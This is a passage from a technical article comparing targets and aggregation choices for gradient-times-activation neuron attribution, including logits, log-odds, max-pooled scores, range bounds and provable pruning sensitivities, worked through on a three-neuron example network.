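Neuron 1 has become far more important to the prediction, but its log-probability score has fallen from 1.08 to 0.13. The loss is minus the log-probability of the label, so the neuron's score is −0.13 if the gradient is taken of the loss instead.

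The log-probability score was already too small before the change, for the same reason. At neuron 1's current activation of 2, the log-probability rises at a rate of only 0.54 per unit of activation, because A is already the likely answer. As the activation falls towards zero, A becomes unlikely and the rate rises to 1.99. The log-odds almost completely avoid this problem in this layer, because they are close to linear in the logits when one alternative to A is much more likely than the others.

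The shrinking does not change the ranking of neurons on a single sample. For the predicted class,

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial h_j} = p_t\,\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial h_j} = p_t(1-p_t)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

so the scores for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by a positive factor that all neurons share. It matters when someone compares or adds up scores from different samples. Log-probability scores then give little weight to confident predictions. Probability scores give little weight to both confident predictions and very unlikely outputs, with the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ largest at a probability of one half. Yamamoto and colleagues' target, the probability of a whole answer, can be very small for a long answer because it is a product of token probabilities.

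Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured the harm this factor does in a related problem, tracing a language model's answers to the training documents behind them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They then used gradients of the loss to rank the training documents for each question. The trained model often confidently predicts the tokens that state a fact, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to a document's gradient.

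Replacing the loss with the negative log-odds removes the factor $1 - p$. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, this moved the relevant document from rank 582 out of 1,000 to rank 1. In a harder test with misleading documents, a simple method that compares gradients found 1% of the relevant documents with the usual loss and 35% with the log-odds. It found all of them when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They took gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations, but the factor comes from the softmax and is the same in both cases.

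Noise also easily obscures small gradients, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out for confident samples. This is a good reason to prefer the logit, the margin or the log-odds on training data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the negative log-probability to match its theory of training, but describes logit gradients as the more common choice.

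### Adding the same amount to every logit

Logits have a weakness of their own. Adding the same amount $g$ to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+g}}{\sum_m e^{z_m+g}} = \frac{e^g e^{z_k}}{e^g\sum_m e^{z_m}} = p_k$$

Adding the same amount $g$ to every class's logit doesn't change the network's predictions, even if $g$ depends on the activations. If $g$ is constant, the gradients don't change either. If $g$ depends on neuron $j$'s activation $h_j$, the neuron's score for every logit changes by $h_j\,\partial g/\partial h_j$.

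For example, adding twice the activation of neuron 3 to each logit in the example network changes the logits from 9, 8 and −6 to 17, 16 and 2, but leaves the probabilities the same. Neuron 3's score for logit A rises from 2 to 10, above neuron 1's, even though neuron 3 still has no influence on the answer. The score is correct for the logit, since removing neuron 3 would now lower logit A by 10, and is misleading only as an explanation of the prediction. The margin, log-odds, probability and loss scores stay the same because the shared amount cancels in each.

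Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed this on VGG-19, an image classifier. They added up the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. But when they used Grad-CAM with the logits to locate a football in a photo, the heatmap moved from the ball to the top-left corner. It stayed there when they chose a different class. The heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

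Lerma and Lucas deliberately altered the network and show only a few images, so we can't infer from their result how large the shared part of the logits is in ordinary networks. But training on the loss wouldn't remove this shared part. The values $p_k - \delta_{ky}$ sum to zero over the classes, so the loss has no gradient in the direction that moves all the logits together.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are meaningless on their own and advise against using them for interpretation. To explain why maps made from these gradients often look sensible, they hypothesize that a logit also reflects how typical an input is of its class, which the probabilities alone do not determine. They tested this by training image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, with an added term that strengthened or weakened this property. They then removed the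 pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured the drop in accuracy. Strengthening the property gave better rankings than ordinary training, and weakening it gave worse ones. This held even when they tested all the rankings on the same ordinarily trained network.

They also show that loss gradients can be manipulated. Adding a tiny but very rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient by any amount. This objection is weaker than the one against logits because it requires a network with an unusually jagged loss, while the shift in the logits can be smooth.

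### How much do the rankings differ in practice?

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the target matters in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using 120 questions from a public dataset. The "contract" is a list of five things to state with any attribution: the number being attributed, what is held fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates its output, and which features can receive a score. Nguyen changed some of these one at a time and used integrated gradients to score the prompt's tokens, not neurons.

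| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings differed even though all three targets concerned the same output token.

The lowest correlation is surprising because log-probability and probability have proportional gradients at any one point, so for a single token the plain score would rank neurons identically for both. The difference probably arises because the probability changes along the path that integrated gradients averages over, so the two targets weight parts of the path differently. Similarly, Lerma and Lucas found that heatmaps from probabilities and log-probabilities were almost indistinguishable for Grad-CAM, which uses one gradient, but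 differed for a variant that combines gradients along a path. The differences between the logit and the other two targets don't depend on a path, since they also appear in the plain scores, including those for neuron 2.

The choice of which features can receive a score mattered about as much as the choice of target. Nguyen found that 29% of the total attribution went to tokens the model had generated earlier in its answer, compared with 25% to the question. Holding those tokens fixed, so that only the prompt could receive a score, changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the original. Nguyen warns that a high score for the model's own earlier words doesn't mean the prompt didn't matter.

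No choice of output has proved best for every attribution method. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) trained image classifiers to give a fixed answer whenever an image contained a particular pattern, then checked which methods located the pattern. Methods based on Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, and those based on integrated gradients did better with logits. Results for methods that use a single gradient with respect to the input varied between datasets, although logits helped them locate the pattern. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

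For language models, *Matryoshka attribution* compared several targets for a method that learns its scores by training, and the difference between two logits generally worked best. Shilov and colleagues also tried the margin and the log-probability of the actual next token before settling on the log-probability of the top token.

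## What changes when the maximum over outputs is taken?

"The maximum over outputs" can refer to several calculations. One is to differentiate the largest logit, so that all neurons get a score for the same output. Another is to score every output separately and keep each neuron's largest score, signed or absolute. This max-pooled score can come from a different output for each neuron. Some pruning methods instead keep a neuron's largest relative contribution to any output.

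The table applies these to the example network, along with two ways of combining outputs without a maximum. $K$ is the number of outputs, $t$ is the output with the largest logit, and $G$ is the set of neurons whose scores for output $k$ have the same sign as neuron $j$'s.

| Quantity | Formula for neuron $j$ | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-logit score | $s_{jt}$ | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
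| Log-sum-exp score | $\sum_k p_k\, s_{jk}$ | 4.92, 1.81, 2 | 1 |
| Sum over outputs | $\sum_k s_{jk}$ | 0, 5, 6 | 1 |
| Signed max-pooled score | $\max_k s_{jk}$ | 6, 4, 2 | $K$ |
| Absolute max-pooled score | $\max_k \lvert s_{jk}\rvert$ | 8, 4, 2 | $K$ |
| Largest relative contribution | $\max_k \big(s_{jk} / \sum_{i\in G} s_{ik}\big)$ | 1, 0.5, 1 | None, for the next layer |

Removing neuron 3 changes no probability. It ranks last by both max-pooled scores, but second by the top logit and first by the sum. Neuron 1 has the largest effect on the prediction, but its sum is zero because its positive scores for A and B cancel its negative score for C.

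One backward pass can compute the gradient of any fixed combination of logits, but taking the maximum over outputs requires all $K$ scores. In the last hidden layer of a simple classifier, this takes almost no computation because the gradients are the output weights. In earlier layers, it takes 1,000 backward passes per image for a classifier with 1,000 classes, and about 128,000 per token position for Llama-3.1-8B. Forward-mode differentiation, which computes the derivatives of all outputs with respect to one neuron in a single pass, would need 14,336 passes for one MLP layer of that model.

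Melander and colleagues wanted to break the scores down into patterns shared by many images. They scored only the top logit to keep their data manageable, and found it sufficient for an accurate reconstruction. Taking the maximum over outputs would also have given one number per neuron and image, but it would have required 1,000 times as many backward passes and mixed together scores for different classes.

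Another option is to score only a few outputs and keep them separate. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, which documents the circuit-tracer tool, gives a default limit of ten logits and a cumulative probability threshold of 95%. In the example network, that threshold would select A and B and leave out C.

### The gradient of the largest logit

As long as one logit is strictly the largest, the gradient of $\max_k z_k$ is the gradient of that logit, so using the maximum as the target gives the top-logit score. This target is a common default in software. The documentation for TruLens, a library for explaining neural networks, lists a target for the class with the maximum output in *Quantities of Interest*. According to TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, this is the default target for scoring inputs, and multiplying the gradient by the activation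 is also on by default.

The top-logit score jumps when the predicted class changes. Suppose the activation of neuron 2 in the example rises from 1 to 4/3, where logits A and B are both 9.33. Just below that point the neurons score 6, 1.33 and 2, but just above it they score 2, 5.33 and 2, because the target is now logit B. The maximum has no derivative at the tie. Two almost identical samples can therefore have very different scores, even if every logit changes smoothly between them.

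Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum:

$$T_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$$

The log-sum-exp function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$ is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $(\log K)/\beta$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is a softmax weight, $e^{\beta z_k}/\sum_m e^{\beta z_m}$, so a neuron's score is a weighted average of its scores for all outputs. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are the network's output probabilities. At the tie between A and B, each of the two gets a weight of about one half, and the neurons score 4, 3.33 and 2. The scores don't jump at the tie, but they change very steeply there when $\beta$ is large.

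With $\beta = 1$, log-sum-exp is also the second term of the loss. Subtracting it from the top logit gives the log-probability of the predicted class, so neuron 1's log-probability score is 6 − 4.92 = 1.08, as before. Log-sum-exp on its own rises by $g$ when every logit rises by $g$, so it does not compare classes, and neuron 3 still gets a score of 2.

"The effect on the top logit" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the change in the originally predicted class's logit or the change in the largest logit. Removing neuron 1 lowers logit A by 6, which matches the neuron's score, but it lowers the largest logit by only 3, from 9 to 6, because logit B is now the largest. The maximum is a convex function of the logits, so in this layer the score can overstate the fall in the maximum but never understate it. An ablation check of top-logit scores should therefore measure the logit of the originally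 predicted class, even if it is no longer the largest.

The same issue affects integrated gradients. If the target is the maximum output at each point on the path from the baseline, the class with the highest output can change along the way. The scores still add up to the change in the maximum, but they may combine gradients of several classes. Fixing the class in advance avoids this mixing.

A maximum can also combine outputs that mean the same thing. A language model can begin a refusal with many different tokens, so no single logit represents refusing. For an audit of methods that pick out neurons, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, define a margin between two sets of tokens:

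$$m(x) = \max_{k\in\mathcal{S}} z_k - \max_{k\in\mathcal{H}} z_k$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the first tokens of phrases that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and $\mathcal{H}$ contains the first tokens of phrases that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The logits come from the last position of the prompt.

If this margin is the target for a gradient-times-activation score, a neuron's score is its score for the refusal token with the highest logit minus its score for the compliance token with the highest logit. Both maxima are taken before differentiation, so one backward pass gives every neuron's score, and all the scores for a prompt use the same two tokens. Any amount added equally to all the logits cancels in the subtraction. The two tokens can differ between prompts, and the scores jump when the token that has the highest logit in either set changes.

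### What max-pooled scores lose

When the maximum comes after differentiation, each neuron picks its own output. Neuron 1's signed max-pooled score is for A, and neuron 2's is for B. Neuron 3 has a three-way tie. The scores no longer add up to any logit: their sum is 12 for the signed version and 14 for the absolute version, while the largest logit is 9. In a layer with completeness, the sum of the signed max-pooled scores can never be below the largest logit:

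$$\sum_j \max_k s_{jk} \;\ge\; \max_k \sum_j s_{jk}$$

The two sides are equal only if a single output is the best one for every neuron at once.

Ranking neurons by their maximum scores can also compare scores for different outputs. Neuron 2 ranks above neuron 3 because its score of 4 for B exceeds neuron 3's score of 2, even though neuron 3 has the higher score for A, the network's actual prediction. Such a ranking may be acceptable for deciding which neurons to keep in a network that must recognise all its classes, but it doesn't explain a particular prediction.

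Comparisons between samples have the same problem, since the selected output can change from sample to sample. How much this matters depends on how similar the neurons' rankings are for different outputs. *Choose Your Neuron* (2018) measured this similarity using the gradient of a class's output, averaged over image positions and not multiplied by the activation. By that measure, the rankings were similar for images of the same class (average rank correlation 0.817) but almost unrelated for different classes (0.076).

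Like the scores for individual logits, max-pooled scores are vulnerable to shifts shared by all logits. Adding twice neuron 3's activation to every logit, as before, raises that neuron's max-pooled score from 2 to 10, the highest of the three. Wang and Wang use this kind of shift as a sanity check on a linear classifier. The shift changes a feature's score for every class, so taking the maximum can't undo it.

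A shift can also change which output the maximum selects. Adding 2.5 times neuron 1's activation to every logit changes the neuron's scores from 6, 2 and −8 to 11, 7 and −3. The absolute max-pooled score therefore changes from 8, for output C, to 11, for output A. The prediction and the neuron's effect on the probabilities do not change.

Absolute values also hide the sign. Neuron 1's score of 8 could equally describe a neuron that strongly supports C. Even with the sign restored, the score would summarize this sample poorly, because C is so improbable. Removing neuron 1 raises logit C from −6 to 2 and C's probability to about 1.7%, which still leaves C in last place. The removal matters because it switches the answer from A to B, but the score of −8 only describes the neuron's effect on C.

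The signed version would not select C here, but it can miss neurons that mainly lower an output. A neuron with scores of −1, −5 and −9 would get a signed max-pooled score of −1, its weakest effect. A neuron with scores of 0, −8 and 0 would get a score of zero, although removing it would raise logit B by 8 and could easily change the answer. Storing the index of the selected output and its sign with each max-pooled score makes these cases easier to interpret and needs no extra backward passes.

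### More outputs give larger maxima

The maximum of several noisy numbers tends to be larger than any one of them would be on average. Suppose a neuron has no particular connection to any output and its scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the expected value of its signed max-pooled score:

| Number of outputs | Expected maximum |
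|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 128,000 | About 4.4 |

Taking absolute values raises the expected maximum further. The expected maximum grows with the number of outputs, though slowly, so max-pooled scores from networks with different numbers of outputs are not on the same scale. When there are 1,000 classes to choose from, a score of 3.24 standard deviations is not evidence of a special connection to the selected class.

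The bias also affects how neurons rank within one network. If the random part of one neuron's scores has twice the standard deviation of another's, its expected maximum is twice as large, even if both average zero. Taking the maximum therefore favors neurons whose scores vary a lot between outputs. Some of that variation is real, since a neuron with large and varied output weights affects the answer, but a single maximum does not separate real variation from noise.

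In a real network the scores are correlated, because classes that share features tend to have similar output weights, as do related tokens. Correlated scores behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so the figures in the table probably overstate the bias for a given number of outputs. Finding out by how much requires estimating the correlations.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) includes a correction of this kind. It tests whether groups of units in a network that reads DNA sequences carry information about differences between cell types beyond what the rest of the layer provides. For each unit and cell type, the test computes a standardized measure of association across many sequences, then takes the largest absolute value. Because this maximum could be large by chance, the test compares it with simulated maxima instead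 of the usual threshold for a single measurement. Each simulated maximum is the largest absolute value in a set of normal draws with the same correlations as the real measurements. The test checks how often these simulated maxima are at least as large as the observed one.

A similar check for max-pooled neuron scores would need an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance, which one sample does not provide. The gradient and activation on a given sample have no sampling error, so "noise" there can only mean variation that would not carry over to other samples.

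### What the absolute maximum guarantees

Unlike a small score for a single output, a small absolute max-pooled score means that the neuron has a small score for every output. Where scores are exact, as in the last hidden layer of a simple classifier, this guarantees that removing the neuron would change each output only slightly on that sample.

Call the absolute max-pooled score of neuron $j$ on this sample $M_j$. Removing the neuron changes each logit from $z_k$ to $z_k - s_{jk}$, so no logit moves by more than $M_j$. The margin between any outputs $k$ and $m$ changes by

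$$\lvert s_{jk} - s_{jm}\rvert \;\le\; \lvert s_{jk}\rvert + \lvert s_{jm}\rvert \;\le\; 2M_j$$

If $M_j$ is at most $\varepsilon$, removing the neuron cannot change any output's log-probability by more than $2\varepsilon$. It also cannot change the prediction if the predicted class leads its closest rival by more than $2\varepsilon$, so a larger margin protects the prediction against the removal of more neurons.

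Neither the top-logit score nor the signed maximum gives this protection. For the neuron with scores of 0, −8 and 0, the signed maximum is zero, and so is the top-logit score if A is the prediction. The absolute maximum is 8, which indicates that some logit will move by that much.

Removing a set of neurons moves each logit by at most the sum of their absolute max-pooled scores, so the prediction cannot change if that sum is less than half the margin. In a layer with thousands of neurons, this bound is likely to be very loose, because it assumes that all the effects push the same logit in the same direction. Adding the neurons' scores separately for each relevant output gives the group's exact effect.

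In the example the margin of A over B is only 1, so the bound can clear a neuron only if its absolute max-pooled score is below 0.5. None of the three qualifies:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute max-pooled score | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Bound on the change in any margin | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Largest actual change in any margin | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the margin of A over B | −4 | +3 | 0 |

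Removing neuron 1 actually changes the prediction. Removing neuron 2 increases A's lead, and removing neuron 3 leaves every margin unchanged because all three logits fall by 2. Neuron 3's bound is 4 because it allows for one logit rising by 2 while another falls by 2. If A led by 5 instead of 1, the bound would correctly rule out a change in prediction from removing neuron 3, but not from removing neuron 2.

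This guarantee doesn't hold in earlier layers, because the score only approximates the effect of removing a neuron. For example, suppose a neuron with activation $h = 5$ feeds a single output, $\text{ReLU}(3 - h)$. The output and its gradient are both zero, so the absolute max-pooled score is also zero, but removing the neuron raises the output to 3. Taking the maximum over more outputs doesn't help if their gradients with respect to $h$ are all zero too.

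### Centring the scores and taking their range

The bound was too cautious for neuron 3 because it counted a change that all the outputs share. One way to remove this part is to centre each neuron's scores, by subtracting their average over the outputs:

$$\tilde{s}_{jk} = s_{jk} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_m s_{jm}$$

*Localizing Predictive Concepts* does this to its class-specific scores before testing, since a component shared by all classes carries no information about the differences between them. Another way is to take the range, the largest score minus the smallest:

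$$R_j = \max_k s_{jk} - \min_k s_{jk}$$

| | Original scores | Centred scores | Largest absolute centred score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6, 2, −8 | 6, 2, −8 | 8 | 14 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 4, 0 | −0.67, 2.33, −1.67 | 2.33 | 4 |
| Neuron 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give neuron 3 a score of zero, and neither is affected by adding the same amount to every logit. The range is also easier to interpret because, where scores are exact, it is the largest change in any margin that removing the neuron can cause. Removing the neuron therefore cannot change the prediction if the range is smaller than the margin between the top two classes. In the last hidden layer, the range equals the absolute value of the activation times the difference between the neuron's largest and smallest output weights. For neuron 1, that is 2 × (3 − (−4)) = 14.

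The range is never more than twice the absolute max-pooled score, so it always gives an equal or better bound on the margins. Half the range is the smallest absolute max-pooled score a neuron could have after the same amount is added to all its scores. For the three neurons, half the range is 7, 2 and 0.

The range can still be too cautious about a particular decision. Neuron 2's range of 4 is greater than the margin of 1, but it comes from the difference between B and C, which doesn't affect A's lead. With the whole row of scores available, one can test the decision exactly. The predicted class $t$ stays strictly ahead after removal if, for every other output $k$,

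$$s_{jt} - s_{jk} < z_t - z_k$$

Neuron 2 passes because removing it changes A's lead over B from 1 to 4 and A's lead over C from 15 to 14, so A stays ahead of both. Neuron 1 fails because the score difference of 4 is larger than A's lead of 1 over B.

Even after centring, having many outputs biases the score upward. For independent standard normal scores, the expected range is about 3.1 with 10 outputs and 6.5 with 1,000, twice the expected maximum in each case. The neurons' scores may also still be for different outputs. Centring gives improbable classes the same weight as plausible ones, so neuron 1's largest absolute centred score is still for C.

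Wang and Wang discuss mean contrast, a method closely related to centring that subtracts the average score of the other classes from a class's own score. For class A, mean contrast gives the example neurons scores of 9, −1 and 0, while the margin of A over B gives 4, −3 and 0. The results differ because C has half the weight in the average. Wang and Wang point out that the average loses information when the other classes have different scores for the same feature.

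In practice, mean contrast can make little difference. Eriksson and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps on a set of bird photos and found that those made with mean contrast looked almost identical to those from the original method. This suggests that the average over the other classes was small in that network, so centring removed little. In their test of small pixel changes, mean contrast also behaved like the plain gradient and mainly raised the class's logit.

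So for explaining one prediction, centring works less well than choosing the right comparison before differentiating. It is more useful when every class matters equally, as when pruning a classifier for general use. If a neuron's scores have a range of zero across the outputs, it could be removed without changing any comparison between outputs on that sample, and the raw maximum would not identify it.

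### Relative contributions in provable pruning

Two pruning methods from the same research group take a maximum over relative contributions in order to prove that a smaller network will behave like the original. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2019), in *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks*, score each filter in a layer by its "sensitivity". If all the weights are non-negative, it is

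$$q_j = \max_{x\in\mathcal{B}}\;\max_i\; \frac{w_{ij}\,h_j(x)}{\sum_m w_{im}\,h_m(x)}$$

$j$ and $m$ index neurons in the current layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to unit $i$ of the next layer, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a small batch of inputs. The denominator is the weighted sum that enters unit $i$, excluding any bias. Its derivative with respect to $h_j$ is $w_{ij}$, so the numerator is an exact gradient-times-activation score with that sum as the target. Dividing by the denominator turns this score into a share of the total.

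The inner maximum runs over the units of the next layer, not the network's final outputs. The outer maximum runs over the inputs in the batch. The gradients are stored weights, so the method needs no backward passes. Liebenwein and colleagues used at most 256 inputs in practice, and pruning took about a minute per network.

With weights of both signs, positive and negative terms could nearly cancel and make the total very small. The full method therefore divides positive contributions by the positive total and negative contributions by the negative total, which keeps every share between 0 and 1. If the outputs of the example network stand in for the next layer, and the batch contains only the one sample, the shares are:

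| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 (of the negative total) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1 (of the positive total) | 1 |

Neuron 3 now ties for first place because it is the only neuron that contributes positively to C, so losing it would remove the whole positive part of C. This matters because the method is meant to preserve the value of every unit in the next layer to within a small percentage, not just the comparisons between classes.

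The method then builds the smaller layer by drawing neurons at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their sensitivities. In the example, the sensitivities add up to 2.5, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Each of the $n$ draws adds the drawn neuron's outgoing weights, divided by the product of $n$ and that neuron's probability. This scales up the weights of less likely neurons more, so on average each unit in the next layer receives its original total. The method removes neurons that are never drawn.

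The maximum makes it possible to prove that the result is usually close to this average. Let $Q$ be the sum of all the sensitivities, and $z_i$ the original total for unit $i$, with non-negative weights. One draw of neuron $j$ contributes

$$\frac{w_{ij}h_j}{n\,(q_j/Q)} = \frac{Q}{n}\cdot\frac{w_{ij}h_j}{q_j} \;\le\; \frac{Q}{n}\, z_i$$

The inequality holds because $q_j$ is at least as large as the neuron's share of $z_i$, so no single draw can dominate any unit's total. If $q_j$ were an average over units instead of a maximum, a neuron that mattered greatly to one unit and not at all to the others would have a low probability. It would rarely be drawn, and would have a very large weight when it was.

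This argument covers the inputs in the batch. For new inputs, Liebenwein and colleagues assume that a neuron's largest share doesn't depend on extremely rare inputs, so a modest batch contains a value close to it. The inequality then holds with high probability up to a constant factor. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on sums of random variables, shows that the number of draws needed for a relative error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $Q/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

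$Q$ also indicates how far a layer can shrink. The shares for each unit add up to 1, so with non-negative weights $Q$ is at least 1. It is close to 1 if each neuron has a similar share in every unit, and equals the number of neurons if each neuron is essential to some unit. Taking the maximum over more units and inputs can only raise $Q$, so the method may keep more neurons than it needs, which is safer for a guarantee than keeping too few.

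*SiPPing Neural Networks* (Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to individual weights. A weight's sensitivity is its largest share of its filter's output over the inputs in a batch and the patches of each input, which are the positions where the filter is applied. There is no maximum over filters, because each weight belongs to only one. One version of the method keeps the weights with the highest sensitivities. With non-negative weights and activations, this version's relative error is at most a constant times the sum of the removed weights' sensitivities, again with high probability for new inputs. The proof only adds up the missing contributions, as in the bound for removing several neurons.

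Baykal and colleagues compared this version with SNIP, a method that ranks weights by the size of the weight times the gradient of the loss. SNIP did much worse on trained networks with repeated pruning and retraining. They suspect this is because the gradients are close to zero after training. Sensitivity avoids the problem because its target is a sum inside the network, not the loss. Sensitivity did about as well as removing the smallest weights, so in this test the guarantee did not produce a smaller network. On untrained networks, SNIP did well, and removing the smallest weights failed at high pruning rates.

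Both guarantees start from the next layer, and errors can grow on the way to the final output, partly because positive and negative contributions cancel. For output C in the example, the positive part is 2 and the negative part is −8, so an error of 1% in each part could add up to 0.1, or 1.7% of the total, −6. If the parts were 10 and −9, the same 1% errors could add up to 19% of the total. Liebenwein and colleagues' bound for the whole network multiplies growth factors of this kind across the layers, so a deep network may need many more neurons to meet it than a single layer would.

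## What is lost when scores are combined across positions and samples?

A gradient-times-activation score describes a neuron on one sample, because the activation and usually the gradient change from one input to the next. If the target is the top logit, the class that logit represents can also change. To decide whether a neuron matters in general, researchers must combine its scores from many samples into one number.

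Even within a single sample, a neuron or feature map (also called a channel) often has many scores, because a language model computes every neuron at each token position and an image classifier applies every filter at each location.

### Averages, maxima and counts

Suppose there are 1,000 samples and three neurons. The "mixed" neuron scores 4 on half of the samples and −4 on the rest. The "rare" neuron scores 100 on one sample and 0 on all the others. The "steady" neuron scores 1 on every sample.

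| | Mixed | Rare | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Maximum absolute value | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| How often it has the largest absolute score | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

Each neuron ranks first on at least one of these measures. The signed mean estimates how much the average target would fall without the neuron. The mean absolute value estimates the typical size of the neuron's effect on a sample, and the maximum estimates its largest effect on any sample. The last row is the top-k frequency with k = 1, which measures how often a neuron ranks among the most important ones, but not by what margin.

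A neuron's scores can easily differ in sign across samples when the target is the top logit. For example, a neuron with a constant activation of 2 and output weights of 2 for A and −2 for B scores 4 whenever the network predicts A and −4 whenever it predicts B. If the two predictions are equally common, the signed mean of its scores is 0, even though removing the neuron would shift the margin between A and B by 8 on every sample.

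It is also realistic for a neuron to matter on very few samples. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so a neuron that matters for only one class matters on one image in a thousand. Averaging its scores over all the images makes the result very small, but averaging within each class does not. Taking the maximum over images also reveals the neuron, but the result can depend on a single odd or mislabelled image, and it tends to grow with more samples, just as it does with more outputs.

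Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, summarised an image classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet images by counting, for each class, how many images had a given channel among the most active. They point out two problems with taking a fixed number k of channels per image. If one channel dominates an image, the count still includes k − 1 others, and if many channels are about equally active, it includes only k of them. They therefore added channels in order of activation until these made up 3% of the layer's total. These counts used only activations, but counts based on gradient-times-activation scores have the same two problems.

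### Why signed loss scores average to zero

The signed mean is especially uninformative if the target is the training loss. Suppose neuron $j$ sends its activation to neurons $m$ in the next layer through weights $w_{jm}$, and let $a_m$ be the weighted sum that enters neuron $m$. By the chain rule,

$$h_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \sum_m w_{jm}\,h_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_m} = \sum_m w_{jm}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jm}}$$

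When training has fully converged, the gradient of the average loss with respect to every weight is zero. The right-hand side then averages to zero over the training set, so every neuron has a signed mean of zero, no matter how important it is. If training penalises large weights (weight decay), the signed mean is instead proportional to minus the sum of the neuron's squared outgoing weights.

Molchanov and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over samples so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. If a neuron's scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8$\sigma$. They also found that pruning by the absolute change in loss gave better accuracy than pruning by the signed change. Within each image, however, they average the signed scores over locations first, so a feature map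 that scores 3 in one place and −3 in another counts as zero on that image.

This order of operations is easy to get wrong in code. If a gate multiplies a neuron's activation on every sample in a batch, the gate's gradient already combines the signed scores of the whole batch, and taking its absolute value afterwards cannot undo any cancellation between them. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) distinguishes this version from the one with a separate gradient for each sample, which it calls "full grad".

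### Token positions and image locations

Summing a neuron's signed scores over positions has a clear meaning. If a gate $\alpha$ multiplies the neuron's activation at all $n$ positions, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,T(\alpha h_{j1},\dots,\alpha h_{jn})\Big|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{jt}\frac{\partial T}{\partial h_{jt}}$$

The sum of a neuron's scores across positions is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the neuron from every position at once. If the scores at two positions are 10 and −10, their sum of zero is correct for removing the neuron at both, but removing it at only one would change the target by about 10. The maximum absolute score estimates the largest effect of removing the neuron at a single position.

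*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) measured how much it matters in GPT-2 small whether absolute values are taken before or after summing over positions. The paper scored edges, the connections between a model's components, instead of neurons. It ranked them first by summing absolute scores over positions and examples, then by summing signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two methods, compared with only 3.9% when the same method was used on different subsets of the data.

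Summing absolute values prevents cancellation, but many small effects can then add up to a higher score than a single large effect. Replacing the sum of absolute scores over positions with their maximum changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with a 3.6% change between subsets of the data.

Haklay and colleagues solve this by scoring each position separately. They tested this on prompts where the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier. The resulting circuit (a part of the model that can perform the task) was about as faithful to the full model as one found by combining positions, and it had orders of magnitude fewer edges. When prompts vary in length, they group tokens by role, such as the subject of the sentence, and sum the signed scores within each group.

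For images, Hohman and colleagues take the maximum over locations, both for activations and for the influence of one channel on another in the next layer. They do this because the maximum shows how strongly a feature such as a car wheel appears, while the sum may reflect how many places it appears in.

### Finding neurons for cultural knowledge

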